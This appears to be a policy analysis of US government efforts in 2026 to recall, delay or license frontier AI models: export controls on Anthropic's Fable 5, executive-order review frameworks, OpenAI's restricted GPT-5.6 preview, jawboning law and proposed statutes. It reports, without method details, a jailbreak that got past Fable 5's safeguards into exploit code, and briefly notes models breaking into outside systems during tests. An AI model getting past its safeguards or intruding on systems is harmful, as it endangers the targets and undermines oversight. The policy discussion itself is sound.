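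In the letter, which Bloomberg published on 16 June, Lutnick relied on two powers. Section 4817(b)(1) of title 50 of the US Code, part of the 2018 act, lets Commerce place interim controls on emerging technology that is essential to national security. Section 744.22(b) of the regulations lets BIS require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence services in certain countries, including China and Russia.

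In *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), the law firm Mayer Brown thinks the models' reported capabilities gave Commerce a factual basis for concern about foreign military intelligence. But it finds no precedent for using that concern to require a licence for every foreigner, whatever their country or purpose. The same ban covered a British nurse using Fable 5 to plan a rota and a Russian intelligence officer. The law firm Steptoe reports that Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a research institute, called the across-the-board restriction "highly questionable".

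A more basic difficulty is that customers receive the model's answers but not its weights. In advisory opinions issued in 2009, 2011 and 2014, BIS took the position that remote use of cloud software is not an export, and Mayer Brown notes that companies have relied on those opinions since. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill to bring remote access under export controls, which suggests that existing law does not cover it.

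The government has two possible replies. One concerns distillation, in which someone puts a huge number of questions to a model and uses the answers to train another. Commerce could argue that, because distillation is possible, access to a model gives away the technology itself. *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, an essay in the Harvard Law Review, finds this unconvincing because the deemed-export rule leaves out object code, the machine-readable form of a program, even though a skilled person can work backwards from it to the source code. If sharing object code does not count as releasing source code, it is hard to see why giving access to a model that can be distilled should count as releasing the model.

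Rozenshtein suggests a stronger reply, based on the model's answers rather than the model itself. The regulations define technology as information needed to develop or use a controlled item. If Fable 5 produced instructions for a foreigner on how to build controlled hacking software, that answer might itself be an illegal export. But most answers contain no such information, so this theory justifies a total ban only if Anthropic's filters cannot separate the dangerous answers from the rest. Lutnick's letter also named the models and did not mention particular kinds of answer.

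Before the letter became public, Rozenshtein wrote that the legal authority was plausible. The *Harvard Law Review* essay, written afterwards, calls it "novel and uncertain". The essay's judgement seems the better one for restrictions on ordinary customers. Commerce had a stronger legal basis for restricting foreign employees who could handle the model's weights, although banning them did the least to protect the public.

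### What a court could do

A weak legal basis would normally invite a lawsuit. Under the Administrative Procedure Act, which governs most federal agencies, a judge can overturn a decision that is arbitrary or lacks evidence. But Congress exempted export controls from that kind of review in section 4821(a) of title 50 of the U.S. Code, which also removes the usual duty to consult the public on new rules.

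A company can still argue that Commerce acted *ultra vires*, or beyond its legal powers, but such a claim is hard to win. In *Federal Express Corporation v. United States Department of Commerce*, FedEx objected to Commerce's practice of penalising it for helping customers break export rules even when it did not know they were doing so. The court rejected the claim. Judge Millett (2022) explained that a challenger must show that the agency broke a clear and specific command in the statute, and that ordinary errors of law or fact are not enough. Millett repeated an earlier court's description of such a claim as "essentially a Hail Mary pass", a desperate long throw at the end of an American football game. In the same month, the same court refused to suspend Commerce's listing of a Chinese textile company (Yale Journal on Regulation, 2022).

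For Anthropic, this meant a judge would probably never have asked whether the jailbreak was serious. The arguments about the meaning of an export would also have been hard to win, since a debatable reading of a statute is not a plain violation of it. Anthropic might have done better to challenge a missed procedural step. On 18 June, four House members, two from each party, asked Lutnick whether Commerce had followed the interagency and public-notice process that the act requires before the department identifies an emerging technology for control (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026). Kessler later confirmed there had been no interagency review and said "is informed" letters do not need one.

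Anthropic did not need to test any of this, because a customer sued first. Legion LegalTech, a legal-software company with employees in Canada, asked a federal court in Washington on 23 June to cancel the order, as The Next Web (2026) reported. It argued, among other things, that Commerce had exceeded its powers. Lutnick withdrew the controls a week later, leaving little for a judge to undo.

Even a strong legal case might not have been decided in time. Forecast International's *Echoes of Export Control Past* (2026) notes that some lawyers had expected courts to throw out another government action against Anthropic, the Pentagon's March decision to label it a supply-chain risk. That label was still in force in June. A developer that loses its main product for a few weeks may find it cheaper to negotiate, even if it has a good argument.

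### How serious the jailbreak was

No court was likely to examine the evidence, so the case for the recall depends on how well that evidence withstands public scrutiny. Nobody disputes that the Amazon researchers got Fable 5 to do security work that its safeguards should have blocked, but there is disagreement about how much that work would have helped an attacker.

Anthropic has given few details. It says the researchers had the model identify several software flaws and, in one case, write code showing how an attacker could exploit a flaw. When Anthropic gave other models the same tasks, several less capable ones, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, found the same flaws. Every model it tested, including its own much smaller Haiku 4.5, could write the demonstration code.

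Anthropic said Fable 5 had been blocking harmless work because the company sets its filters to refuse many requests that are probably innocent. This leaves a wide safety margin that a dangerous request would have to get past. In Anthropic's view, the Amazon method got into that margin but not through it. Anthropic also said that nobody had found a universal jailbreak for Fable 5.

These tests show that the particular results in Amazon's report were nothing special, but not what a determined attacker might have got from the same method on harder targets, where the model underlying Fable 5 is much stronger than Haiku 4.5. Anthropic says the method exposed none of those stronger abilities, but it was judging its own product while trying to get it back on sale.

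Officials described a much more serious problem. Sacks said the jailbreak made possible the "operability of a cyber weapon" and accused Anthropic of putting a consumer product ahead of safety. An unnamed official blamed the company's "recklessness" and said its conduct had damaged trust, according to Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*. Neither offered technical evidence. The public knows the Amazon researchers' findings mainly from people who have read their report.

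One of those readers was Katie Moussouris, who runs the security firm Luta Security and has held two government advisory roles on cybersecurity. Anthropic asked her to review the report. Fortune (2026) reported that she found the safeguards easy to get around but concluded that Fable 5 was worth more to defenders than the method was to attackers. In an Atlantic article that Willison (2026) quotes, she described what had happened as "the model working as intended" for defence. She said Anthropic was not paying her, but it did choose her, and she signed the security researchers' open letter against the controls. Her review therefore carries less weight than one from a reviewer both sides had picked.

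CAISI, the government's own testing centre, was the best-placed neutral judge. Kessler told Congress that CAISI, not BIS, should assess models. Anthropic says CAISI's researchers tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". This is Anthropic's account of CAISI's view, and strong safeguards can still have a flaw, but it is awkward for the government that its testers apparently praised the safeguards whose weakness had justified the order.

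Anthropic's argument is stronger, based on the public evidence. Officials may have had classified reasons that would change that judgment, and supporters of the recall power can fairly say that some reasons must stay secret. But officials could have shown any such reasons to members of Congress in private, as the four House members offered to arrange.

### The terms on which the models came back

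While waiting for the government to change its mind, Anthropic trained a new filter that blocks the reported method in more than 99 per cent of cases. The filter also blocks harmless requests more often during ordinary programming, so Fable 5 was slightly less useful when it returned.

Lutnick set out the terms in his letter of 30 June, which Reuters saw. Sobhan (2026), in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*, lists what Anthropic had agreed to do:

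- look for security risks and deal with them without waiting to be told;
- work with the government on protocols for Mythos, Fable and future models;
- report malicious activity to the government.

Commerce kept the right to bring the controls back if Anthropic failed to meet these commitments or if circumstances changed. Almost anything could count as a change of circumstances, and Lutnick did not say when this right would expire. The order had covered two models, while the commitments extend to models that Anthropic had not yet built.

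In its own post, Anthropic promised to give officials earlier access to important new models and their safeguards, tell them quickly about significant jailbreaks, and provide computing power for government testing. It presented this as an extension of its nearly two years of work with the government. That may be true, but the company made these promises while its most valuable products were under threat.

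The limits on Mythos 5 show how an order can continue to affect a model's release after it has been withdrawn. Lutnick announced that Anthropic no longer needed a licence to export Mythos 5 or Fable 5, as quoted in Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*. On the same day, Anthropic wrote that it was still coordinating with the government to widen access to Mythos 5 among its American and foreign partners, although the withdrawn order no longer required it to do so. Kessler told the House committee that other companies now know BIS has "tools at our disposal" if they do not follow the voluntary route in Executive Order 14409.

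### Would the same standard stop every release?

On the night of the order, Anthropic argued that if the government recalled every model with a narrow jailbreak, it would "essentially halt all new model deployments". No developer has shown that it can prevent every jailbreak, as Anthropic had said when it launched Fable 5. As far as anyone knows, then, such a policy would leave no frontier model on the market.

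But the government never adopted that rule. According to Sacks, it acted because the jailbreak was serious and Anthropic would not fix it. That is a much narrower standard, which a developer could meet by fixing serious faults promptly. Anthropic's two weeks of work on the new filter suggest that a fix was possible, but also that officials could have set a deadline for it and left the model running in the meantime.

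In the five months after June, OpenAI, Google and Anthropic itself all launched stronger models, and Commerce issued no similar order to another developer. This does not refute Anthropic's warning, which applied only if the government treated all developers alike. But it raises the question of why the government acted against only one company when Anthropic said that rivals' models could do the same things.

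Many people suspected that the export order was motivated by a grudge against Anthropic. In February, Trump had told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's models after the company refused to let the Pentagon use them for mass domestic surveillance or autonomous weapons. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth celebrated the export order in June. Senator Mark Warner told CyberScoop that the administration's record on export controls and its hostility towards Anthropic raised "serious questions" about its motives. But there is some evidence against a grudge, since the complaint came from one of Anthropic's investors and the government lifted the order within three weeks, when a longer ban would have hurt the company far more. The motive remains unclear, though it would have mattered less under a better procedure.

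### Recall with a fair procedure

Brad Carson, who leads the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, said the government must be able to "even block the deployment of advanced AI models in extraordinary situations", according to MacKenzie in *Trump Admin Blocks Anthropic’s Latest AI Model*. But he thought the Fable 5 order did not meet the basic requirement that such decisions follow clear rules, apply equally to every company and be protected from impulse and political favour. He warned that a badly run recall could weaken American AI companies and still let dangerous models through.

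Carson's view keeps the most persuasive part of the case for recall, that somebody must be able to act quickly when a company will not. Much of what Carson wants can happen after the model is offline, or long before any emergency. This weakens an objection that a defender of the June order might raise, that procedure takes time and a foreign intelligence service will not wait for a hearing.

The Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets* proposes a procedure of this kind. Commerce would publish in advance the criteria for restricting a model, including how to distinguish a fault the developer can patch from a national emergency. It would need a written finding of broad, continuing harm before it acted, and would send that finding to congressional committees within 48 hours. An order would lapse after 30 days unless officials renewed it with new evidence.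 BIS would enforce restrictions only on a written finding from CAISI, so the people who tested the model would have to put their names to the conclusion.

In the case of Fable 5, the written finding would have mattered more than the expiry date, which would have made little difference because the order lasted only 18 days. Six days after the order, the four House members were still asking Lutnick what evidence he had, whether other models could do the same things and who would decide when Fable 5 could return. Under the proposed rule, congressional committees would have had the government's evidence by 14 June, and Anthropic would have had a specific claim to answer. If the evidence was as strong as Sacks suggested, the rule would have placed very little burden on the government.

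## The view that government should ask and companies should agree

Even when the procedure is fair, a recall takes a tool away from people who already rely on it. Officials can avoid this by raising concerns before launch and asking the developer to start with a small group of users. Supporters of this approach want the government involved in release decisions but would leave the company legally free to refuse.

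A request is quick because officials don't have to write a rule or find a legal power that fits, as Commerce had to with Fable 5. They can also adjust the limit to suit the model. They can agree to twenty customers one week and more the next, and drop the request if the tests go well.

Officials may also know things that the developer does not. *U.S. to Evaluate Upcoming Models*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports that Google, Microsoft and xAI agreed in May to give government testers versions of their models with few or no safeguards. Anthropic and OpenAI had accepted similar terms in 2024. The testers come from several departments, including Defense, Energy and Homeland Security. They can compare unreleased models from rival companies, which the companies cannot do, and ask colleagues what foreign hackers are attempting. Officials can act on the answer even if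 it is secret, because they do not have to defend a request in public.

A limited preview also gives defenders a head start. According to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), about 50 partners used Mythos Preview to find more than 10,000 serious flaws in less than two months. Anthropic added that the slow part of the work was now checking each flaw, telling whoever maintained the software, and writing and distributing a fix. Because those steps take time, the head start is a better argument for a preview of several months than for one of two weeks.

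Finally, supporters argue that a licensing system would need an office, forms and criteria. It would probably remain after the worry that led Congress to create it had passed, whereas a request applies only to the release it concerns. The lobbying firm BGR called a voluntary framework "a workable starting point" after Trump adopted one in Executive Order 14409.

### The text of Executive Order 14409

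Trump's order gave officials 60 days to create a voluntary framework and the classified test that the NSA director uses to identify covered frontier models. The test measures only cyber capabilities, so the ability to help someone make a biological weapon would not qualify a model as a covered frontier model.

Ropes & Gray warns that developers may not know in advance whether a model will pass the test, because its threshold is secret. Trump's order, as published in the Federal Register, helps somewhat by letting developers ask about models they are still building and allowing officials to share their assessments with developers "as appropriate".

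The developer of a covered frontier model can then give the government access for up to 30 days before the model's planned release to "other trusted partners", and can work with officials to choose those partners. Officials must accept suitable protections for the developer's trade secrets and suitable limits on how they use the model. This part of the order does not require developers to participate.

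Under the order, the 30-day period ends when the first outside partners receive the model, which may be long before the public does. Many news reports described the period differently. Gold wrote that companies would submit models 30 days before release, and Roytburg and Nolan wrote of 30 days before "broader release". If a developer planned a limited preview for 1 October and a general release for 1 November, the news reports' version would give officials the model in early October, at about the same time as the partners. Under the order, officials could have it from the start of September, before anyone else outside the company.

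The 30 days are a maximum, so a developer could offer a week. But the wait before general release could be much longer than 30 days, because Trump set no limit on the partner stage that follows. Defenders would have to wait too. If Anthropic had followed this procedure with Mythos Preview, the Project Glasswing partners might have started searching for flaws a month later. Officials could use the month to search for flaws themselves, and another part of the order told them to set up a clearinghouse where government and industry would coordinate such searches and distribute patches.

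The clause against licensing is narrower than the White House has suggested. A White House official described the order as barring any mandatory federal licensing or preclearance of AI models, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). Under the clause's wording, nothing in section 3, which covers frontier models, authorises officials to create such a requirement. Officials keep any similar power they have under other laws, because section 5 preserves each department's existing legal authority. Commerce used export controls against Anthropic ten days after Trump signed the order. A developer could not have relied on the clause in court either, since section 5 rules out any enforceable right against the government.

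### From 90 days to 30

Trump had planned to sign an earlier draft on 21 May, in front of the heads of the AI companies, but he called off the ceremony a few hours before it was due to start. That draft would have let the government have a model for up to 90 days before other partners received it. Some people in the industry wanted 14 days, according to BGR.

Trump told reporters that he disliked "certain aspects" of the order and did not want to get in the way of America's lead over China. Nextgov's *White House postpones signing of AI executive order* (2026) quotes him as saying it "could have been a blocker". Some of Nextgov's sources said instead that the signing was postponed because several chief executives could not attend.

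David Sacks, who had stepped down in March, seems to have had more to do with it. The Standard, a Hong Kong newspaper, relays reports that officials had believed Sacks supported the order. The night before the planned signing, he began to warn that a voluntary review might one day become mandatory, and he called Trump in the morning. Zuckerberg and Elon Musk, the head of xAI, also spoke to Trump in the final hours, according to Axios' *Anti-"doomer" feedback derails Trump's AI executive order* (2026). Musk denied that he had talked the president out of signing and said he did not know what was in the order. Trump's public explanation is close to Sacks's argument, so Sacks's influence is fairly well supported.

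Sacks had a point about voluntary rules, although within a month he was defending a compulsory order against Anthropic. The draft also drew practical objections. One of Axios' sources asked why the Treasury should take a leading role in finding and fixing AI models' security flaws, which CISA and NIST usually do. The same source wondered whether a company that had shared a model with Washington for 90 days would have to withhold it from allied governments that wanted to run their own tests. A 90-day wait could also erase most of a leading company's advantage.

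Anthropic and OpenAI, the two companies with the most experience of government testing, were less worried. Fortune (2026) reported the day after the cancelled ceremony that both had indicated they favoured the voluntary system.

BGR found only two notable changes in the revised order, which Trump signed in private. The order shortened the 90-day period to 30 days and formally added the Commerce Secretary to the officials to consult, whereas the draft had bypassed the Secretary and named the director of NIST. Sean Cooksey, a managing director at BGR and a former counsel to Vice President JD Vance, concluded that Sacks had won the battle over the delay but "lost the war", because Trump had signed practically the same document.

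### The GPT-5.6 preview

GPT-5.6 was ready before the framework. OpenAI had been showing the model to officials for about a month, and Altman had discussed it at the White House in early June, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026). On 24 June, he told employees that the company would begin with a limited preview because the government had asked for one, The Information reported. According to Gizmodo, the request came from two White House offices, one of them led by Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director.

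A source told Axios that officials had stepped in because GPT-5.6 Sol had "Mythos-like" capability. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) supports that comparison. It reports that the model was competitive with Mythos Preview on ExploitBench, a test of how well models can exploit software flaws, and needed only about a third as much output. The request was reasonably consistent, since officials were asking OpenAI to do with a comparable model what Anthropic had chosen to do in April.

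The preview began on Friday 26 June with around 20 companies, a tighter limit than OpenAI had expected. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Readies GPT-5.6 Launch as White House Lifts Restriction Request* cites a Politico report that the company had not originally planned to restrict the model at all. OpenAI's announcement attributes the phased release both to the government's request and to safety, because the company's tests could not cover every way people might use the model or combine it with other tools. If Politico's report is right, that uncertainty alone had not persuaded OpenAI to restrict the model.

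OpenAI used the extra time to continue testing. It had already run an automated search for universal jailbreaks that took the equivalent of more than 700,000 hours on one high-end AI chip. During the preview, outside experts kept trying to defeat the safeguards by hand, and OpenAI asked its partners how often the filters blocked legitimate work. CAISI ran further tests, and OpenAI kept technical staff in Washington to answer questions.

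Late on Tuesday 7 July, OpenAI announced that all three GPT-5.6 models would go on general release that Thursday. OpenAI released them on 9 July, as Axios' *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 and ChatGPT Work tool* (2026) reported. The limit had lasted 13 days, about the "couple of weeks" Altman had hoped for and told staff to expect.

For supporters of requests, this went almost as well as it could have. Officials got more testing, and most customers waited less than two weeks for a product they had never used. Fable 5 customers, by contrast, lost a product in the middle of their work and did not know when it would return. The benefit to defenders was probably small, because 20 companies cannot find and fix many flaws in 13 days. OpenAI complained that a process like this "keeps the best tools" from cyber defenders, among others.

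### Who approved the early customers

In its public announcement, OpenAI described its early users as trusted partners "whose participation has been shared with the government". On its own, this wording suggests that the company chose its customers and then told officials who they were.

Altman's memo to staff gave a different impression, because it mentioned approval "customer by customer". According to WIRED magazine's report *OpenAI Has New AI Models. Here’s Why You Can’t Use Them*, OpenAI executives said in a briefing on 26 June that officials gave feedback on the company's list, but could not explain how the officials judged the names. The executives expected to add more customers the following week, including some abroad.

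The White House denied that it approved releases. When Axios reported in July that the administration had given OpenAI a "green light" for general release, an official replied, "No such permission is required or granted."

These accounts are more compatible than they seem. The White House was probably right about the law, since OpenAI did not need a permit to release GPT-5.6. But if OpenAI sent officials a list of customers, waited for their reply and dropped anyone they objected to, then officials were approving its customers in practice.

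Altman's memo is the best guide to what happened, because he had little reason to exaggerate the government's role to his own employees. The White House had a reason to play that role down, since approving individual customers looks a lot like the preclearance that Trump's order had disclaimed. OpenAI also had reason to be tactful in public, as it was helping the same officials design the review framework. It remains unclear what feedback the officials gave. If they rejected several names, they had much more control than if they only read the list and acknowledged it.

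### The earlier objection to Mythos Preview

Two months before the GPT-5.6 request, which Axios called the first of its kind, officials had already tried to influence who could use a frontier model. At the end of April, members of the administration told Anthropic that they disagreed with its plan to give about 70 more companies and organisations access to Mythos Preview, according to Lowenkron and Anderson's *Anthropic plan to expand Mythos access opposed by White House* for Bloomberg. The Next Web's *White House opposes Anthropic’s plan to expand Mythos access to 70 companies* reported that this would have brought the total with access to about 120.

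Besides security, the officials had a more self-interested concern. They worried that Anthropic lacked the computing power to serve more customers without slowing the government's own use of the model, according to a Wall Street Journal report that Lowenkron and Anderson cite. Anthropic replied that computing power was "not a constraint" and that it was discussing additional partners with the government, Axios reported in *Washington has a new Anthropic problem* (2026).

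On 2 June, about five weeks after the objection became public, Anthropic extended access to around 150 new organisations in more than 15 countries, about twice the number that officials had opposed. Anthropic said it had first spent several weeks working with the government, its existing partners and others. Its announcement does not mention the dispute. Officials may have changed their minds, or Anthropic may have met their conditions.

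The claim about GPT-5.6 is therefore accurate only in a narrow sense. OpenAI received the first known request to restrict a model before its launch, but Anthropic had already faced an objection to expanding an ongoing preview. Neither company was legally required to comply.

The earlier episode also shows a weakness in the case for requests. A government that wants faster service for itself is not protecting the public, but officials who make a private request do not have to say which of their reasons matters most. If they had needed a written finding, like the one the Atlantic Council proposed for recalls, they would have found it hard to list faster service for the government as a reason.

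### Whether a company can refuse

OpenAI could legally have opened GPT-5.6 to everyone on 26 June. Cybersecurity Dive, a trade publication, asked the company why it had agreed to a non-binding request, but got no answer. OpenAI gave a partial explanation in its announcement, where it called the limited preview "the strongest path to broader availability in the coming weeks". Since OpenAI could have made the model broadly available that day, this explanation makes sense only if the company expected that going ahead without the officials' agreement would cause trouble later.

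The order against Anthropic two weeks earlier was an example of such trouble. If Sacks's account is correct, Commerce issued it after Anthropic turned down a request. By 26 June Anthropic and OpenAI were in similar positions. Lutnick had just allowed Anthropic to offer Mythos 5 to a list of approved organisations, and OpenAI was offering GPT-5.6 to a list that officials had seen. Anthropic was restricting access under an order and OpenAI was doing so voluntarily, but the effect was the same for customers on neither list.

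WIRED's report concluded that cooperation with the government on a launch "doesn't seem all that voluntary". Jonathan Iwry, a fellow at the Wharton Accountable AI Lab, had already accused the government of turning existing legal powers into "a backdoor licensing regime", Roytburg and Nolan report. Part of the worry is that a company can only refuse an unwelcome request and see what happens, whereas if it were denied a licence it could usually ask for reasons and challenge them.

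The government is also an important customer. Jessica Tillipman, who teaches procurement law at George Washington University, told Axios in May that regulating by contract gives the agency that negotiates the contract "a huge amount of power". She was discussing the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic, but any developer with federal contracts has the same reason to stay on good terms with officials.

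Meta's experience suggests that companies have some room to refuse, or at least to delay. By late June, Meta was the only major American developer without a testing agreement like those in NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, and officials were pressing it by email to accept one. The Next Web's *The US is pressing Meta to let it review its AI* (2026), which relays a New York Times report, described this as "pressure rather than penalty". Meta said it expected to sign soon. Fortune (2026) reported that in early August Meta joined other companies at a White House meeting on the draft review framework, which officials did not plan to publish.

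Meta had therefore held out for several weeks without any reported penalty. But officials were asking it for access to its models, not to delay a finished product, so they had less reason to hurry and Meta had less to lose by talking. The comparison with OpenAI mainly shows that the pressure on a company depends on what officials want from it and how soon.

Companies also face more pressure to join as others do. Ropes & Gray expects that a voluntary framework with wide participation may become a standard of care, the level of caution that a court expects of a reasonable company. If criminals later used a model whose developer had skipped the review, the victims' lawyers would ask why, so developers would have a reason to take part even if no official threatened them.

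Most likely, OpenAI was willing to cooperate in general, disliked this particular limit and thought it unwise to refuse. Fear was probably not its only reason for agreeing, since it had favoured voluntary vetting in May and wanted a say in the framework.

### The law on informal pressure

American lawyers call it "jawboning" when officials pressure a private company to do something the officials could not lawfully order. Officials may argue, criticise and persuade, but the First Amendment, which protects speech and the press from the government, bars them from using threats to suppress speech. Most of the law on jawboning concerns how to tell persuasion from threats.

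The leading case is *Bantam Books v. Sullivan*, which the Supreme Court decided in 1963. A Rhode Island commission had been writing to book distributors about titles it considered objectionable for young people. It thanked them in advance for their cooperation and reminded them that it could recommend prosecutions. A police officer would then visit a distributor to find out what he had done about the list. The commission could not ban a book or fine anyone, and its lawyers argued that it was only giving advice, but the Court held that it was running an unconstitutional system of informal censorship. Reason's *The Supreme Court Ruled Against 'Informal Censorship' 6 Decades Ago* (2026) explains that suggestions cross from persuasion into coercion when they amount to commands, even if the agency making them cannot enforce them.

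The Court returned to the subject in 2024, in *NRA v. Vullo*. Maria Vullo, New York's financial regulator, had urged insurers and banks to reconsider their ties with the National Rifle Association, a gun-rights group. The NRA claimed she had also privately told the insurer Lloyd's that she would overlook unrelated violations if it stopped doing business with gun groups. All nine justices sided with the NRA, but they decided only that its allegations, if true, were enough for its case to continue. Platformer's *The campaign to make it illegal for ChatGPT to criticize Trump* slightly overstates the ruling by describing it as a finding that New York had improperly tried to punish political speech.

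The test in *Vullo* is whether a reasonable person would understand the official's conduct, in context, as a threat of government action meant to punish or suppress speech. Judges consider the official's words and tone, whether the official has regulatory power, whether the recipient felt threatened, and whether the official mentioned any consequences, but no single factor is decisive.

Lower courts had long disagreed about which kinds of government pressure violate the First Amendment. Lakier (2026), in *Enforcing the First Amendment in an Era of Jawboning*, argues that *Vullo* should end the disagreement. On her reading, the Court made officials' intentional use of their informal power central to the question.

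On the factors alone, a claim about GPT-5.6 would be arguable. The two White House offices that made the request do not license or punish AI companies, but the commission in *Bantam Books* had no such powers either. Lutnick, who also spoke to Altman about the model, had such powers and had just used them against Anthropic. Against the claim, OpenAI has publicly described a request, not a threat, and the official reason was security. A judge would want to know what officials said in private, just as the Court considered Vullo's conversations with Lloyd's.

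### Why the test may not fit a model release

Both cases were about suppressing speech, and courts have not settled whether releasing an AI model is speech. A developer could argue that releasing a model is like publishing a book, because people use models to get text and ideas. The free-speech group FIRE wants the government to apply the First Amendment to what AI systems write, and warns of censorship through jawboning if it does not.

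The government would reply that it was limiting access to a tool that can help people break into computers, and was not concerned with any opinions in the model's output. This is a good reply for working attack code, but it is less convincing for the model's other uses, because the preview kept all of GPT-5.6 from the public, including its ability to write essays and explain tax forms. A court might ask why officials did not request a limit on the cyber functions alone. Officials could answer that such a limit depends on safeguards, and that they had just seen Amazon's researchers get around Anthropic's safeguards.

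The purpose of the pressure is a further difficulty. The officials in *Bantam Books* objected to what the books contained, and the NRA alleged that Vullo wanted to punish it for its views on guns. If officials pressed a developer to stop its chatbot from criticising the president, the case would closely resemble *Vullo*. A request to delay a model because it is good at finding software flaws has a different aim. Lakier's emphasis on intention would probably help the government here, unless evidence emerged that security was a pretext.

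A lawsuit would also need a plaintiff who could trace their harm to the government. In *Murthy v. Missouri*, another 2024 case, the Supreme Court rejected a suit by people who blamed federal officials for the removal of their social media posts, because they could not show that official pressure, rather than the platforms' own policies, had caused the removals. A customer left out of the GPT-5.6 preview would face the same problem. Legion LegalTech could base its lawsuit over Fable 5 on a signed letter from the Commerce Secretary, but an OpenAI customer would have had only news reports and a blog post in which the company gave its own safety reasons.

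FIRE has proposed a law that would require federal officials to disclose their communications with online services, including chatbots, about moderating content. The law might help with this problem, though a request to delay a whole model may not count as content moderation. OpenAI knows exactly what officials said and could bring the strongest claim. But it had released its model generally by 9 July, and it will need the same officials' goodwill for its next release.

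## The view that a law should say who can block a release

A company that needs officials' goodwill will rarely take them to court, so judges get few chances to set limits on the kind of pressure Anthropic and OpenAI faced in June. Supporters of a statute want Congress to set those limits in advance. The law would say which office can block a release, on what grounds and by what process.

Supporters can point out that officials gave neither company a full explanation or a fixed end date for its limit. A statute could require the government to publish its criteria, explain each decision and decide by a deadline, and it could let developers appeal to a court. It would also apply to every developer that fits its definition, so a careful company would not lose customers to a rival that officials had never contacted.

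Even without a new law, the Commerce Department could quickly publish criteria for recalling a model, but a later secretary could drop them just as quickly. Congress would have to change the law to give developers a full appeal, because it put most export-control decisions beyond the courts' reach.

In *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt*, Ramzanali and Lenhart (2026) compare the government's present methods to the shortcuts programmers take to meet a deadline, because stretching a law written for another industry gets a quick result but makes the next problem harder to fix. They cite the legal scholars Timothy Meyer and Ganesh Sitaraman, who call such action "presidential regulation" and consider it less transparent, accountable and stable than a statute. Ramzanali and Lenhart want Congress to create an expert agency whose duties would include enforcing safety testing.

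A constitutional argument also supports such a law. In *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), the Supreme Court held that an agency needs clear authorisation from Congress before it decides a question of vast economic and political significance. Control over which AI models Americans may use could easily be such a question. A statute would provide the authorisation, but it would not settle whether the First Amendment protects the release of a model.

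### What Anthropic has asked for

Anthropic published its first full proposal on 10 June, two days before the Commerce Department's order. The company had previously supported state laws that make developers describe their safety practices, but its *Policy on the AI Exponential* argued that "transparency alone is no longer sufficient". In an accompanying essay, Amodei compared frontier models to cars, aeroplanes and drugs, which are useful but can kill many people if designed badly. He wanted a regulator like the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which must certify an aircraft design before an airline can fly it. He also thought Trump's executive order should go further and make testing mandatory, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026).

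The proposal covered only large developers. The Indian Express' *Anthropic wants tougher AI rules, new safety framework seeks stronger government oversight* describes these as companies that train a model with more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (individual calculations) and have over $500 million a year in AI revenue or over $1 billion in AI research spending. Officials could block a model that posed a significant risk of catastrophe through biological weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control or automated research. Fines would depend on a company's worldwide revenue and rise with each repeat violation.

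Developers would also have to publish a risk report at least every six months, report serious security incidents within 15 days and hire an independent evaluator, according to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*. Anthropic suggested a system for rating evaluators and assigning them to companies, because a developer that chooses its own evaluator can pick the most lenient one.

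When the order arrived, Anthropic repeated that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but through "a statutory process that is transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts".

By October Anthropic had a draft bill, which Politico obtained. Under the draft, officials could block a model only if it threatened more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, according to TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026). That threshold is high enough that officials could not block a model for helping criminals steal $200 million. California's 2025 law on frontier models, SB 53, uses the same figures to define catastrophic risk.

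### The five principles of 30 November

In his November essay, Amodei outlined five elements of a future law. The fullest short account of the details comes from an opponent, Hot Air's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026):

1. Developers would assess a frontier model's risks before training it or using it internally, as well as before release. They would disclose serious incidents to the public and share sensitive material with evaluators or regulators.
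2. Government agencies, or private organisations that they license, would test models for biological, cyber, loss-of-control and other national-security risks. The government could block commercial release, internal use or training if it found an unacceptable risk, after following a defined administrative process.
3. Every frontier company would have to admit embedded evaluators, whom Amodei compares to the supervisors who work inside large banks.
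4. A company would have to wait, at first for perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using a significantly more capable model to improve future frontier models. An agency could lengthen the wait, and work on safety would probably be exempt.
5. An agency would set capability thresholds, each with its own safety and security requirements, and would block models that passed a threshold without meeting them.

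Scripps News points out that several of these go beyond the White House accord Anthropic signed in September, particularly the rules on internal use and mandatory testing. Over the summer, models from several companies broke into other organisations' systems during tests. A law limited to commercial release would not have covered those models while they were unreleased.

The second and fifth principles both allow blocking, but they require different findings. Suppose a model can break into most hospital networks and its developer has weak protection against theft of the weights. Under the second principle, officials would have to show that the resulting risk was unacceptable. Under the fifth, they would need to show only that the model had passed the threshold and that the developer had not met the security requirement, even if no attack was likely soon. A company could contest a finding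 under the fifth principle more precisely, because it depends on test results rather than a forecast. But the fifth principle also gives officials a much broader power, and it fits poorly with the October draft, which tied blocking to a specified amount of harm.

Amodei also considered limiting the computing power that companies spend on AI research. Johnson reports that Amodei is more "enthusiastic" about blocking releases, because a company that can proceed as soon as its safeguards are good enough has a reason to improve them. Amodei suggests letting the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, which appears to be CAISI under a new name, decide whether to block a release.

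The waiting period in the fourth principle would delay a company's use of a new model to build a successor, but not the model's release. A company that finished training a model on 1 March could not use it to build a successor until 30 April at the earliest, or 30 May under the longer wait, but could sell it to the public in the meantime. Congress would therefore have to decide whether competitors that bought access could use the model for their own research during those weeks. If they could, the rule would slow the model's maker and help its competitors.

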